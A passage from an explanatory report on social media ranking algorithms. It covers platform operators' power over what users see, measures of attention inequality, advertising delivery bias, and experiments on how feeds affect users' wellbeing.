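| Adding the box and moving the result down one place | 53% |
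| Adding both and moving the result down one place | 66% |

The 66% figure is the one most likely to be quoted, but it has the weakest support. Only 3.2% of the clicks came from searches with a shopping box, which leaves fewer than 2,000 clicks spread over several arrangements. The participants were also people the researchers had contacted personally or by email. The basic position effect is much better supported, because it rests on far more data and the Commission had found a similar loss for a two-place drop in Britain.

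The researchers measure Google's power over a business by the share of its traffic that Google can redirect. Suppose 80% of a site's visitors come from Google, 70% of those arrive while the site is in the top two results, and a change to the results page reduces those clicks by about 53%. Multiplying these figures gives the share of the site's traffic that Google can redirect, roughly 30%. The 80% figure is close to what the Commission found for price-comparison sites, but the 70% figure is an assumption.

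No outsider has published an equally controlled version of this study for a social media feed, and it isn't obvious whether the operator's power would be larger or smaller there. People using a search engine want something in particular, which should make them harder to steer than people scrolling idly, but skipping a post takes only a flick of the thumb. The method also assumes that one person's ranking doesn't affect another person's behaviour, which isn't true of feeds. A post that loses early readers also loses their likes and shares, so changing the feed for a few volunteers would probably understate what the operator could do by changing it for everyone.

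### Whom the ranking serves

An operator could have great power over its users and spend it all on giving them what they want. Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent (2024), in *Push and Pull*, try to measure how far it does. They define attentional agency as the ability to direct attention according to one's own desires, goals and intentions, and they set the user against an "advocate", such as an advertiser or influencer, who wants to be seen. The platform picks the order of posts that maximizes

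λU + (1 − λ)V

where U is the value of the feed to the user, V is its value to the advocate, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the platform chooses. Items lower down count for less, because they get less attention. "Pull" is the value the user actually gets, divided by what they would get if the platform served only them (λ = 1). "Push" is the same fraction for the advocate, measured against a platform that served only the advocate (λ = 0).

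A hypothetical feed has two slots, and the second gets half as much attention as the first. Post A is worth 10 to the user and post B is worth 6. An advertisement is worth 2 to the user and 8 to the advertiser, who gets nothing from either post.

| Order | Value to user | Value to advertiser | Pull | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 13 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| A, then advertisement | 11 | 4 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
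| Advertisement, then A | 7 | 8 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

The platform chooses the middle row for any λ between a half and two-thirds. The user then loses 15% of the possible value, and the advertiser gets half of what it could have had. Both scores can be 1 at once if the user and the advertiser want the same posts, but if their wishes are exactly opposed, the platform has to favor one over the other.

The measure's weakness is that platforms infer what users value (U) from what they click and watch, so a feed that exploits a compulsion can get a perfect pull score. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge this, citing addiction and divisive content as cases where attention doesn't reflect wellbeing. The ceiling also depends on what the platform currently knows, so an operator that understands its users badly can still score 1 by making the best use of that knowledge. Platforms already compute most of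 the quantities involved, but outsiders don't have them.

In economics, a "rent" is income beyond what a competitive market would allow. O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato, in *Algorithmic Attention Rents*, argue that platforms become better at extracting rents from users, suppliers and advertisers as they grow, because their algorithms control where attention goes. In the table, moving from the first row to the third earns the platform a rent of this kind, provided the user stays. *Amazon's Algorithmic Rents*, a later paper by Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato, suggests that people do stay, since shoppers who rely on the ranking may keep clicking advertisements for worse products if those come first. The paper calls a platform dominant when it can disregard some of what it knows about quality and still make a profit.

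That definition suggests a test in which the platform makes its ranking slightly worse and measures how much business it loses. Platforms run such experiments all the time and keep the results. O'Reilly and colleagues want the law to require platforms to disclose the operating metrics they use to allocate attention. This seems the right request, because their theory is hard to test without those metrics.

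### When a few people changed what millions saw

Few effects have been measured, but there are well-documented cases of owners and executives using their power. In the quickest, Twitter boosted Elon Musk's posts by a factor of 1,000. During the Super Bowl on 12 February 2023, a post by President Biden drew about 29 million views and a similar one by Musk drew about 9 million. According to *Platformer*, Musk's cousin messaged the company's engineers at 2:36 the next morning to call this an urgent problem, and about 80 people worked on it. By that afternoon, the engineers had boosted Musk's posts and exempted them from filters that hold back other people's posts.

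Multiplying a post's score by 1,000 nearly guarantees it the top place in a ranking system, though it doesn't multiply the post's views by 1,000. A post that would have scored 0.001 scores 1, well above both posts in the invented example at the start. Many users complained that Musk's posts had filled their feeds, and Twitter later reduced the multiplier.

Later evidence from outside the company is weaker. In 2024, Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic found that views of Musk's posts rose by 138% from about 13 July, more than for comparable accounts. They suggested that a change to the algorithm explained the rise. However, Musk endorsed Donald Trump that day, shortly after a gunman shot at Trump, and this could have increased Musk's audience without any change to the algorithm.

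Meta's changes to political content were slower and affected far more people. Facebook began testing a reduction in political posts in early 2021, after Zuckerberg said users were tired of politics. According to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* described in 2023, these posts fell from 6% of views in the feed around the 2020 election to less than 3%. In February 2024 Instagram and Threads stopped recommending political posts from accounts that users didn't follow, unless users changed a setting. On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Trump's second inauguration, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would bring political content back on all three services, and said users were starting to ask for it again.

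We can roughly estimate the first of these. If political posts take as long to read as any others, someone who spends half an hour a day on Facebook went from nearly two minutes of politics to less than one. Some of that fall would have happened anyway after the election, so it is not a clean lower bound on Meta's power. The change is small for one person, but Facebook has billions of users. The documents also suggest that established news publishers lost more views than outlets that users trusted less. The *Journal* reported that users disliked the change, but Facebook kept it for years.

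The dispute over TikTok was about who should control its recommender. A 2024 US law required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see it banned, partly because members of Congress feared that the Chinese government could use the recommender to shape what Americans saw. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, relying on the risk to users' data and leaving aside the question of manipulation. On 22 January 2026, a new joint venture took over the American service. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15%, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%. Under the deal, the venture retrains the recommender on American users' data, hosts it with Oracle and sets the rules for removing content. ByteDance licenses the underlying algorithm to the venture and still runs advertising and e-commerce.

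TikTok said it had 200 million American users, none of whom had any say in who would control their feed. The new operator can change what they see by retraining the model, without announcing a new objective. Within days of the change in control, users accused the service of suppressing posts critical of the government. TikTok blamed a power failure at a data centre. Outsiders had no good way to tell which explanation was true, which suggests how much the arrangement relies on trust in the operator.

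### Whether users can leave

One response to concerns about operator power is that nobody has to use these services, so the threat of users leaving should deter an operator from abusing its power. A US court examined a version of this argument in detail and largely accepted it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, sued Meta in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC claimed that Meta had a monopoly in "personal social networking". According to A&O Shearman's *Meta "Holds No Monopoly" And Defeats FTC Antitrust Lawsuit*, this market included only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and the tiny MeWe. After a six-week trial, Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025.

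The judge in the FTC's case against Meta first decided that the FTC had to show that Meta has monopoly power now, not just that it had it when the case began, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Federal Court Doesn't "Like" FTC Claim That Meta Is a Monopolist*. He then found that TikTok and YouTube belong in the same market as Meta's apps, and that Meta has no monopoly when they are included. The apps had developed "nearly identical" features, as the opinion put it (quoted in Steptoe's *Musings on Meta*), and people treated them as alternatives. Kellogg Hansen (2025), the law firm that defended Meta, lists the evidence that persuaded him: field experiments, usage data, platform outages and India's ban on TikTok. All showed large numbers of people moving between Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube.

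This is strong evidence that the services compete for time, and that an operator whose feed bores people will lose some of that time to rivals. It is much weaker evidence about power over what people see, because an outage only shows where users go when an app stops working. If an operator halves the political posts or boosts one man's account, the app still works, and users may not know that anything has changed. In an early trial, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues saw no sign that users had noticed their swapped results, even though the swaps moved nearly half of the top result's clicks. But in the Google case, an earlier experiment on Bing had to stop after a week because users were reacting badly to the poorer results. Competition probably restrains changes that users notice, but leaves an operator fairly free to make others.

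TikTok's transfer is a small test of what happens when users notice. The analytics firm Sensor Tower found that Americans deleted the app at about two and a half times the usual rate in the days afterwards, but the number of active users barely changed. People who leave a platform alone lose touch with everyone who stays, even when a similar service exists. Bluesky, an alternative for X's critics, passed 20 million accounts in November 2024, a small fraction of the audience X reports.

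Competition between platforms may make their objectives worse. If attention is scarce and platforms take it from one another, each has a reason to make its service more compulsive than a monopolist would, because it loses more when a user switches to a competitor than when the user puts the phone down. Users choosing among feeds that all maximize engagement can't get a different objective by switching.

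The judge left open whether Meta had a monopoly when it bought Instagram and WhatsApp, as Sullivan & Cromwell point out. He was also not asked about Meta's performative power, which is how far a change in its ranking alters what its users read or do. A firm can have a great deal of performative power without having a monopoly.

One of the judge's main findings suggests that the operator has more discretion. Hogan Lovells' *Federal judge says Meta is not a monopoly* quotes his account of a shift from feeds "full of friends' posts" to AI-recommended short videos from strangers. In August 2026 Meta told the appeal court that friends' posts make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's, as MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) reports. Meta argues that these figures prove it competes with TikTok. They also mean that users' choice of friends now determines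 very little of what they see, and that the ranking determines most of the rest.

In October 2026 the FTC asked the appeals court to reinstate its antitrust case against Meta, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). The US Chamber of Commerce has taken Meta's side. If the FTC won and forced Meta to sell Instagram, someone other than Zuckerberg would set Instagram's objective. The new owner would have much the same power over Instagram's users as Meta has, unless the sale came with something like interoperability or middleware that let people change how their feeds are ranked without losing their network.

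## Measuring how unequally attention is shared out

An operator that controls what people see can also influence whose content gets attention. A ranking system can widen the gap in attention between a few popular creators and everyone else, or between political or social groups. It can also make some users less likely than others to see an advertisement for a job or a home, even when the advertiser wanted to reach them all. To show that ranking caused such a gap, a researcher has to compare the feed with an alternative, and different alternatives can lead to opposite conclusions.

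### Top share and the Gini coefficient

The simplest measure of inequality is top share, the percentage of all views that goes to the most-viewed creators, often the top 1%. The Gini coefficient, which economists use mainly for income and wealth, takes every creator into account. It is the average difference in views between two creators picked at random, divided by twice the average number of views:

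G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of views creator i gets, n is the number of creators and x̄ is the average number of views per creator. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all creators get the same number of views and close to 1 when one of very many creators gets all the views.

Suppose ten creators share 100 views, first in a chronological feed and then in a ranked one.

| Feed | Views per creator | Top creator's share | Average difference | Gini |
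|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 14, 13, 12, 11, 10, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 | 14% | 2.8 | 0.14 |
| Ranked | 46, 20, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 | 46% | 11.7 | 0.58 |

The average is 10 views in both feeds, so each Gini is the average difference divided by 20.

A feed's Gini depends heavily on which creators the researcher includes. If ten more people had posted and nobody had seen their posts, including them would raise the chronological feed's Gini from 0.14 to 0.57, almost as high as the ranked feed's, even though the other creators' views stayed the same. Two Ginis are therefore comparable only if they cover the same kind of population.

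A high Gini coefficient isn't necessarily unfair. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) proposes setting an exposure target for each creator and measuring inequality in the ratio of actual exposure to target. If each creator's target share of views equals their share of posts, and the top creator in the ranked feed wrote 46% of the posts and got 46% of the views, that creator is exactly on target, though someone still has to justify the choice of target.

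### Measurements on Twitter and X

The largest published measurement came from inside Twitter. In *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics* (2022), Lazovich, Belli and colleagues studied more than 100 million accounts that posted in August 2021. They counted how often people saw each author's posts, liked them, replied to them, shared them or clicked through to the author's profile. For each measure, the Gini coefficient was above 0.95 and the top 1% of authors received more than 70% of the total. By comparison, *Attention Inequality in Social Media* (2016) puts the Gini coefficient in the United States below 0.5 for income and around 0.8 for wealth.

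The Twitter figures are so high partly because they include authors who got no response at all. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), an audit of X during the 2024 US election, calculates the Gini only among the accounts that appear in a single test account's timeline. Comparing its results with Twitter's therefore can't show whether attention on the platform has become more or less equal.

Lazovich and colleagues also separated views by how each post had reached the reader. Views of posts from followed accounts were more evenly spread than views of suggested posts from strangers. The difference was largest among authors with few followers and almost disappeared among those with very many. Suggestions therefore seem to have given a few small accounts a large audience and most of them none. The researchers attribute this to Twitter finding many suggestions through the follower network,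 so that each new follower could also bring an author's posts to that follower's own followers.

Researchers who compared seven measures rated top share the most useful, largely because people without training can understand it. Few engineers would know how to interpret a rise of 0.02 in the Gini coefficient.

The study had no unranked feed to compare with, so these results don't show how much of the inequality was caused by ranking. Attention on Twitter was very unequal before ranking began. *Attention Inequality in Social Media* found that the top 1% of sampled users received about half of all retweets and two-thirds of mentions, in data that almost certainly predate the ranked timeline.

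*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* more directly compares what the accounts its volunteers followed had posted with what Twitter showed the volunteers. The Gini coefficient was 0.72 for posts published and 0.83 for posts shown. The most active tenth of accounts wrote just over half of the posts, while posts from the tenth shown most often made up more than 70% of what the volunteers saw. Both coefficients have wide ranges around them, but they suggest that ranking increased an already large inequality.

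### How popularity feeds on itself

Successful creators may simply be better than others. To separate quality from luck, a researcher would have to run history several times and see whether the same people succeed. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did roughly this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of them young Americans. A fifth of the participants chose songs knowing only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the rest among eight "worlds", where people could also see how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

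In the first experiment, each participant saw the songs in a random order. In the second, participants in the eight worlds saw them ranked by number of downloads, much as in a popularity-ranked feed. In both experiments, success was more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. It was also less predictable, since the same song could do well in one world and badly in another. The best songs, judged by the independent choices, rarely did poorly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the others.

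Random assignment makes the effect of visible popularity hard to dispute. Inequality and unpredictability were greater in the second experiment, which suggests that ranking by popularity increases both. That comparison is weaker than the randomized one, because the page layout also changed and the share of women among participants rose from 36% to 74%.

A follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, showed participants false download counts that reversed the songs' true popularity. Among 12,207 participants, the false popularity of most songs became real over time, though the market as a whole did not stay reversed.

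*Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (Morini, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,000 users who reacted to posts picked at random from their feeds, so a post's quality could not affect the reactions it got. When the feed ranked all posts by popularity, reactions in the first two hours predicted later exposure with a correlation of 0.98. The Gini coefficient among creators was 0.85, compared with 0.32 in a chronological feed, and more than two-thirds of creators were never recommended to anyone. Real feeds are less extreme because they also use other signals. In the same simulation, the correlation stayed below 0.24 when the ranker combined several signals.

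### Political groups

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally a feed shares out attention, but not who benefits. In the ten-creator example, it would still be 0.58 if all the creators in the top half belonged to one party. In *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness*, Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues (2024) recommend inequality measures as a rough substitute for comparing groups when a platform doesn't know which groups its users belong to. Politicians' parties are public, so researchers can compare the parties directly.

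Twitter had an unusually good way to do this. When it introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological feed. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group, which had nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. They tracked posts by 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries from April to August 2020. Their measure was

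amplification = (share of ranked-feed users reached / share of chronological-feed users reached) − 1

If a party's posts reach 10% of people with the chronological feed and 15% of people with the ranked one, the party's amplification is 50%.

In six of the seven countries, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. In Britain, it amplified the Conservatives by 176% and Labour by 112%. In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. Where far-left and far-right parties had many seats, ranking generally amplified them less than moderate parties.

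The result disappears when individual politicians are compared. Some gained 400% and others lost reach, but party made no detectable difference. Huszár and colleagues explain that politicians' audiences overlap, and a party's reach counts each person only once. Suppose two politicians from one party each reach the same 100 people in the chronological feed, and each reaches 150 in the ranked one. If they both reach the same 150 people, the party's amplification is 50%. If only 50 people see both of them, the party reaches 250 people and its amplification is 150%, although each politician's is still 50%.

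The main weakness is that the groups affected each other. People with the chronological feed saw posts that people with the ranked feed had chosen to share, which probably made the measured differences too small. The ranked feed also included some posts from accounts that users didn't follow, so part of the amplification may come from these suggestions rather than from reordering. The results do not show why the right gained more, though parties may have used Twitter differently. X has since replaced the ranking system, so the figures are evidence only about Twitter in 2020.

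### Job and housing advertisements

For advertisements, the most important inequality is among the people who might see them. Facebook gives each advertising slot to the advertisement with the highest total value, which is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the predicted chance that the user will respond, plus a score for quality. If the model predicts that men are twice as likely as women to click on an advertisement for lumber jobs, the first part of its total value is twice as high for men. The advertisement then wins more slots in men's feeds, even if the advertiser asked to reach everyone.

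In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent more than $8,500 on Facebook advertisements to test whether advertisements with the same target audience reached different groups of people. Among job advertisements with the same targeting, the most extreme cases reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs. Housing advertisements also reached different racial mixes despite identical targeting and budgets.

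One of their experiments helps explain why. The researchers made stereotypically male and female images so transparent that users saw only a white square, and Facebook still delivered them to different audiences. Users could not have been reacting to the pictures, so Facebook's software must have classified the images and predicted who would be interested.

In June 2022 Meta settled a housing discrimination case with the US government. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System for housing advertisements. The system compares each group's share of an advertisement's views with its share of all advertising views among the people eligible to see it:

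variance = ½ × Σ |group's share of this advertisement's views − group's share of eligible views|

If men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience, but men get 40% of the views and women 60%, the variance is 10%. Meta's software then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to close the gap. Among advertisements with at least 1,000 views, 91.7% must have a variance below 10% by gender, and 81% must have one below 10% by estimated race. The department's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* announced that Meta would be under court oversight until 27 June 2026.

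Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, point out that Meta could meet these targets without helping many people. The settlement counts views, not viewers, so showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal. It also gives large and small advertisements equal weight. Using data on political advertisements, the researchers calculated that leaving out the largest 19% of advertisements would exempt 79% of all views.

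The researchers then ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, labelling one of each pair as housing to switch the system on. In all 18 pairs that tested variance by race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. But with the system on, the advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached rose by 12%. In four of six comparisons using a hair product advertisement, both groups saw less of it. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, where it barely changed the audience.

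The reduction in variance may look larger than it was. Meta doesn't publish the eligible shares, so the researchers estimated them from the advertisements that had the system switched on, which makes those advertisements appear closer to the target. The findings on reach and cost don't depend on this estimate. The costs were also avoidable, since the researchers tested splitting the advertiser's budget instead, and this reached more people in every group for less money than Meta's system did.

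### When everyone depends on one system

A creator overlooked by one magazine editor can try another, but if every editor uses the same software, the second attempt is likely to fail for the same reason as the first. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analyse this problem, which they call algorithmic monoculture, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of candidates, and each can use either a shared algorithm or its own less accurate judgement. Each firm may do better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two together can end up with worse employees than if both had used their own judgement. The second firm to choose gains nothing from consulting the same ranking, whereas an independent assessment might catch someone the algorithm underrated.

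Replacing independent editors with a shared system can shut out more good creators, even if the system makes fewer mistakes. Suppose three editors each overlook a good creator 20% of the time, independently of one another. All three overlook the same creator 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), or 8 good creators in every 1,000. If they switch to a shared system that makes half as many mistakes, all three overlook the same 100 in every 1,000, more than twelve times as many.

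A social media feed differs somewhat because it ranks posts separately for each user, so a creator who doesn't suit one person's feed can still do well in another's. Monoculture applies to the errors that personalization leaves in place, such as when a model misreads a dialect or has too little data on newcomers. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) found that on Bluesky, where users can choose among many custom feeds, posts with identical text ranked lower when their author was new to the feed. A newcomer can try another feed, but that won't help much if they all favour established authors.

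Language models may spread such errors across services, since many services could build their recommenders on the same few models. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) examines such recommenders using posts by Twitter users who had answered a YouGov survey. As its title indicates, a model can disadvantage a demographic group just by favoring certain content.

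### When ranking helps unknown creators

Recommendation can also spread attention more widely. Fletcher, Ormosi and Savani (2023), in *Recommender Systems and Supplier Competition on Platforms*, describe a Spotify field experiment in which personalized podcast recommendations made each listener's choices less varied but increased the variety across all listeners. This can happen when people who used to play the same few hits each settle into a different niche. The review also cites research in which overall variety fell, so the effect depends on the system.

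Personalization matters to niche creators because they need the platform to find the few people who would be interested in their work. In the model from *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, limits on the use of personal data can leave talented creators in small categories without a viable audience. Evidence that a platform can make an unknown creator famous is weaker. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence recommendations*, discuss a study that found large effects from Spotify's popular playlists, but they note that it covered only songs that made or narrowly missed a playlist, and these songs were already among the most successful.

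Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Tech Policy Press' *Making Amplification Measurable* lists a chronological feed, a random selection and an earlier version of the recommender as possible baselines, and argues that none of them is neutral. A chronological feed favours people who post often and already have followers. Suppose a newcomer gets 10 views in a ranked feed, and would have got 12 in a chronological feed of everyone's posts, 2 in a popularity chart and none in a feed limited to followed accounts. Ranking has reduced the newcomer's views by a sixth compared with the first baseline, multiplied them by five compared with the second, and provided all of them compared with the third.

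In the simulation by Morini and colleagues, whether ranking appears to raise or lower the share of posts seen also depends on which chronological feed it is compared with. When the feed drew posts from the whole platform, 38.5% of posts reached at least one user. When it gave up to 60% of its places to followed accounts, 93.1% did. Ranking this second feed by popularity lowered the share to 74.3%, which was still nearly double that of the platform-wide feed. The Gini coefficient among posts was 0.84 with popularity ranking, compared with 0.57 and 0.68 for the two chronological feeds, so ranking divided exposure less equally even when compared with the feed that showed fewer posts.

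## Testing for harm to the people who use the feed

People who say that a feed harms its users may mean that it keeps them watching longer than they want, that ranking leads some of them into long runs of harmful content, or that the system changes what they want. Each claim could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence. A test account can show what TikTok recommends to a new user who lingers on sad videos, but not how those videos affect a person. A survey can show that heavy users are unhappier, but that may be because unhappy people spend more time on their phones. The best way to find out whether a feed makes people unhappier is to change the feed, or the time spent on it, for a random group and compare them with everyone else.

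### When longer sessions leave users worse off

Platforms tend to treat time spent as a sign that users like what they get. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* how this can go wrong even if the platform cares only about its users' welfare. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has finished the potato chips and refills the bowl. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

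In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and only the reflective self's view counts as the user's welfare. The user sees one item at a time. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gets an average value v from each item while it is interested, gives up W by not doing something else, and stays interested after each item with probability q. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it, but the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. On average:

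items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that the reflective self wants, and the second covers the overrun. If welfare would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app. Here are some invented cases with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
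| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Too hard to put down | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

If the platform tests the second and third kinds of content against the starting point, sessions get 60% longer in both tests, but welfare rises in one and falls by more than half in the other. The platform can't tell which has happened from session length alone. The last two rows also show a familiar pattern, in which somebody uses an app more and more and then abruptly deletes it.

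Content that appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable, so it isn't always bad for people. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. Welfare is then highest at p = 0.5, where the user views 6 items and gains 6. A platform that maximizes session length would push p to about 0.9, where the user views between 13 and 14 items and gains nothing.

The model is theoretical and doesn't estimate how long real overruns are. It is also optimistic, because the reflective self foresees the overrun and stays away if the visit isn't worth it, so nobody is worse off for having the app. Real people may not predict their own behaviour so well.

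### What users say they want to see

Researchers can ask people what they want if their behaviour can't reveal it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). A browser extension collected the first ten posts in each person's ranked timeline, and the researchers gathered the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the posts in random order, without knowing which timeline each had come from, and said how each post made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it.

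Overall, users liked the ranked posts slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD). A standard deviation is a measure's typical spread, and an effect of 0.2 SD is conventionally considered small. But users liked the ranked political posts 0.18 SD less than the chronological ones. Posts in the ranked timeline expressed more anger (by 0.47 SD) and left readers angrier (by 0.27 SD), though also a little happier. Twitter's own experiments had already shown that ranking made people spend more time on the service. So the mismatch between what held people's attention and what they said they wanted was mainly about politics. The study is weak evidence that people dislike ranked feeds in general.

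Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each person from the ten posts, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted to see. These posts were less angry and less partisan, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from showing fewer posts in which the other political side attacked the reader's own. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking by stated preference could therefore show people more of what they already agree with. The researchers could reduce this problem by breaking ties in favour of posts without hostility.

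The third timeline is only a rough guide to what a platform could do with its whole pool of posts, because it was chosen from just twenty, about half of them picked by Twitter's engagement ranking. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Data collection began on 11 February, two days before Twitter's engineers boosted Elon Musk's posts, so the ranking may not have been typical. The ratings are reactions to single posts and can't show whether anyone's life got better or worse.

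Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap on X in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, the study of 715 American users that linked X's ranking to engagement. The researchers asked people how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30), but the values that X's ranking amplified tended not to (correlation −0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

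Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but they also replied to argue, and X gives predicted replies heavy weight. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Of the 961 likes, reposts and replies the researchers recorded from 149 people, only about 65 (6.8%) were replies. They say the mechanism still needs an experimental test.

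### How much use people would rather avoid

The best estimate of unwanted use comes from a 2020 experiment by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, described in *Digital addiction* (2026). They had about 2,000 American adults install an Android app that measured their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They defined addiction as a combination of habit formation, where using something today makes a person use it more later, and a self-control problem, where a person plans to use something less and then fails to. The experiment let them measure the two separately.

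To measure habit formation, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group used the apps for 56 minutes a day, or 39%, less than the control group. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using them for 12 minutes a day less. To measure self-control problems, the researchers gave another random group a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps. The tool was optional, but 89% used it, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. People were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, though someone who could simply decide to stop would have no reason to pay for it.

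The researchers fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that people would use the apps 31% less, a reduction of 48 minutes a day, if they had no self-control problems. The estimated excess varied widely. It was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 for 13%. People also consistently underestimated their future use, so the far-sighted reflective self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model forecasts behaviour better than real people do.

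Random assignment makes the drops in use convincing, but the 31% also depends on the model's assumptions. The researchers guided people through setting their limits, and they say the tool would probably have had less effect without this. The experiment predates the spread of short-video feeds, which may be harder to stop using. It also doesn't show how much of the excess comes from ranking, because notifications, messages from friends and boredom bring people back too, and the total includes web browsing.

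People can overuse an app and still be better off having it. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across the United States, but they also cite estimates that a single social media platform is worth between $50 billion and $300 billion a year to its American users. In the group paid to use the apps less, an overall index of wellbeing rose by 0.09 SD, mainly because people found it easier to concentrate. The researchers found no clear effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety.

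### Leaving Facebook or Instagram

A much larger experiment did find an effect on mood. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. They offered a random 27% of these users $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks, and offered the rest $25 to deactivate for only the first week. Paying both groups to leave made everyone feel part of the same kind of study. Afterwards, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

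Emotional state improved by 0.060 SD among people who left Facebook and by 0.041 SD among those who left Instagram. The Facebook result is statistically solid, but the Instagram result is not significant once the researchers adjust for the many other outcomes they tested. They cite a review in which the average psychological intervention improved emotional state by 0.27 SD, so leaving Facebook had a little over a fifth of that effect.

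The average effects are small, but a few people could still be seriously harmed. The experiment may also understate the effect of giving up feeds altogether. Phone records showed that people spent most of the time they saved by leaving Facebook, and all of the time they saved by leaving Instagram, on other apps. The Instagram result therefore compares Instagram with its replacements, which may have included TikTok or YouTube. Participants also left while their friends stayed. Allcott and colleagues' 2026 paper cites survey research by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues suggesting that some people use social media mainly because everyone else does, and would prefer that nobody had it.

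The main limitation for judging a feed's objective is that leaving a platform removes everything on it, including the advertisements, friends' photos and election arguments as well as the ranking. The results are good evidence about Facebook and Instagram as whole products in 2020, but they don't show whether different ranking weights would have made those products any better for people.

### Runs of harmful videos

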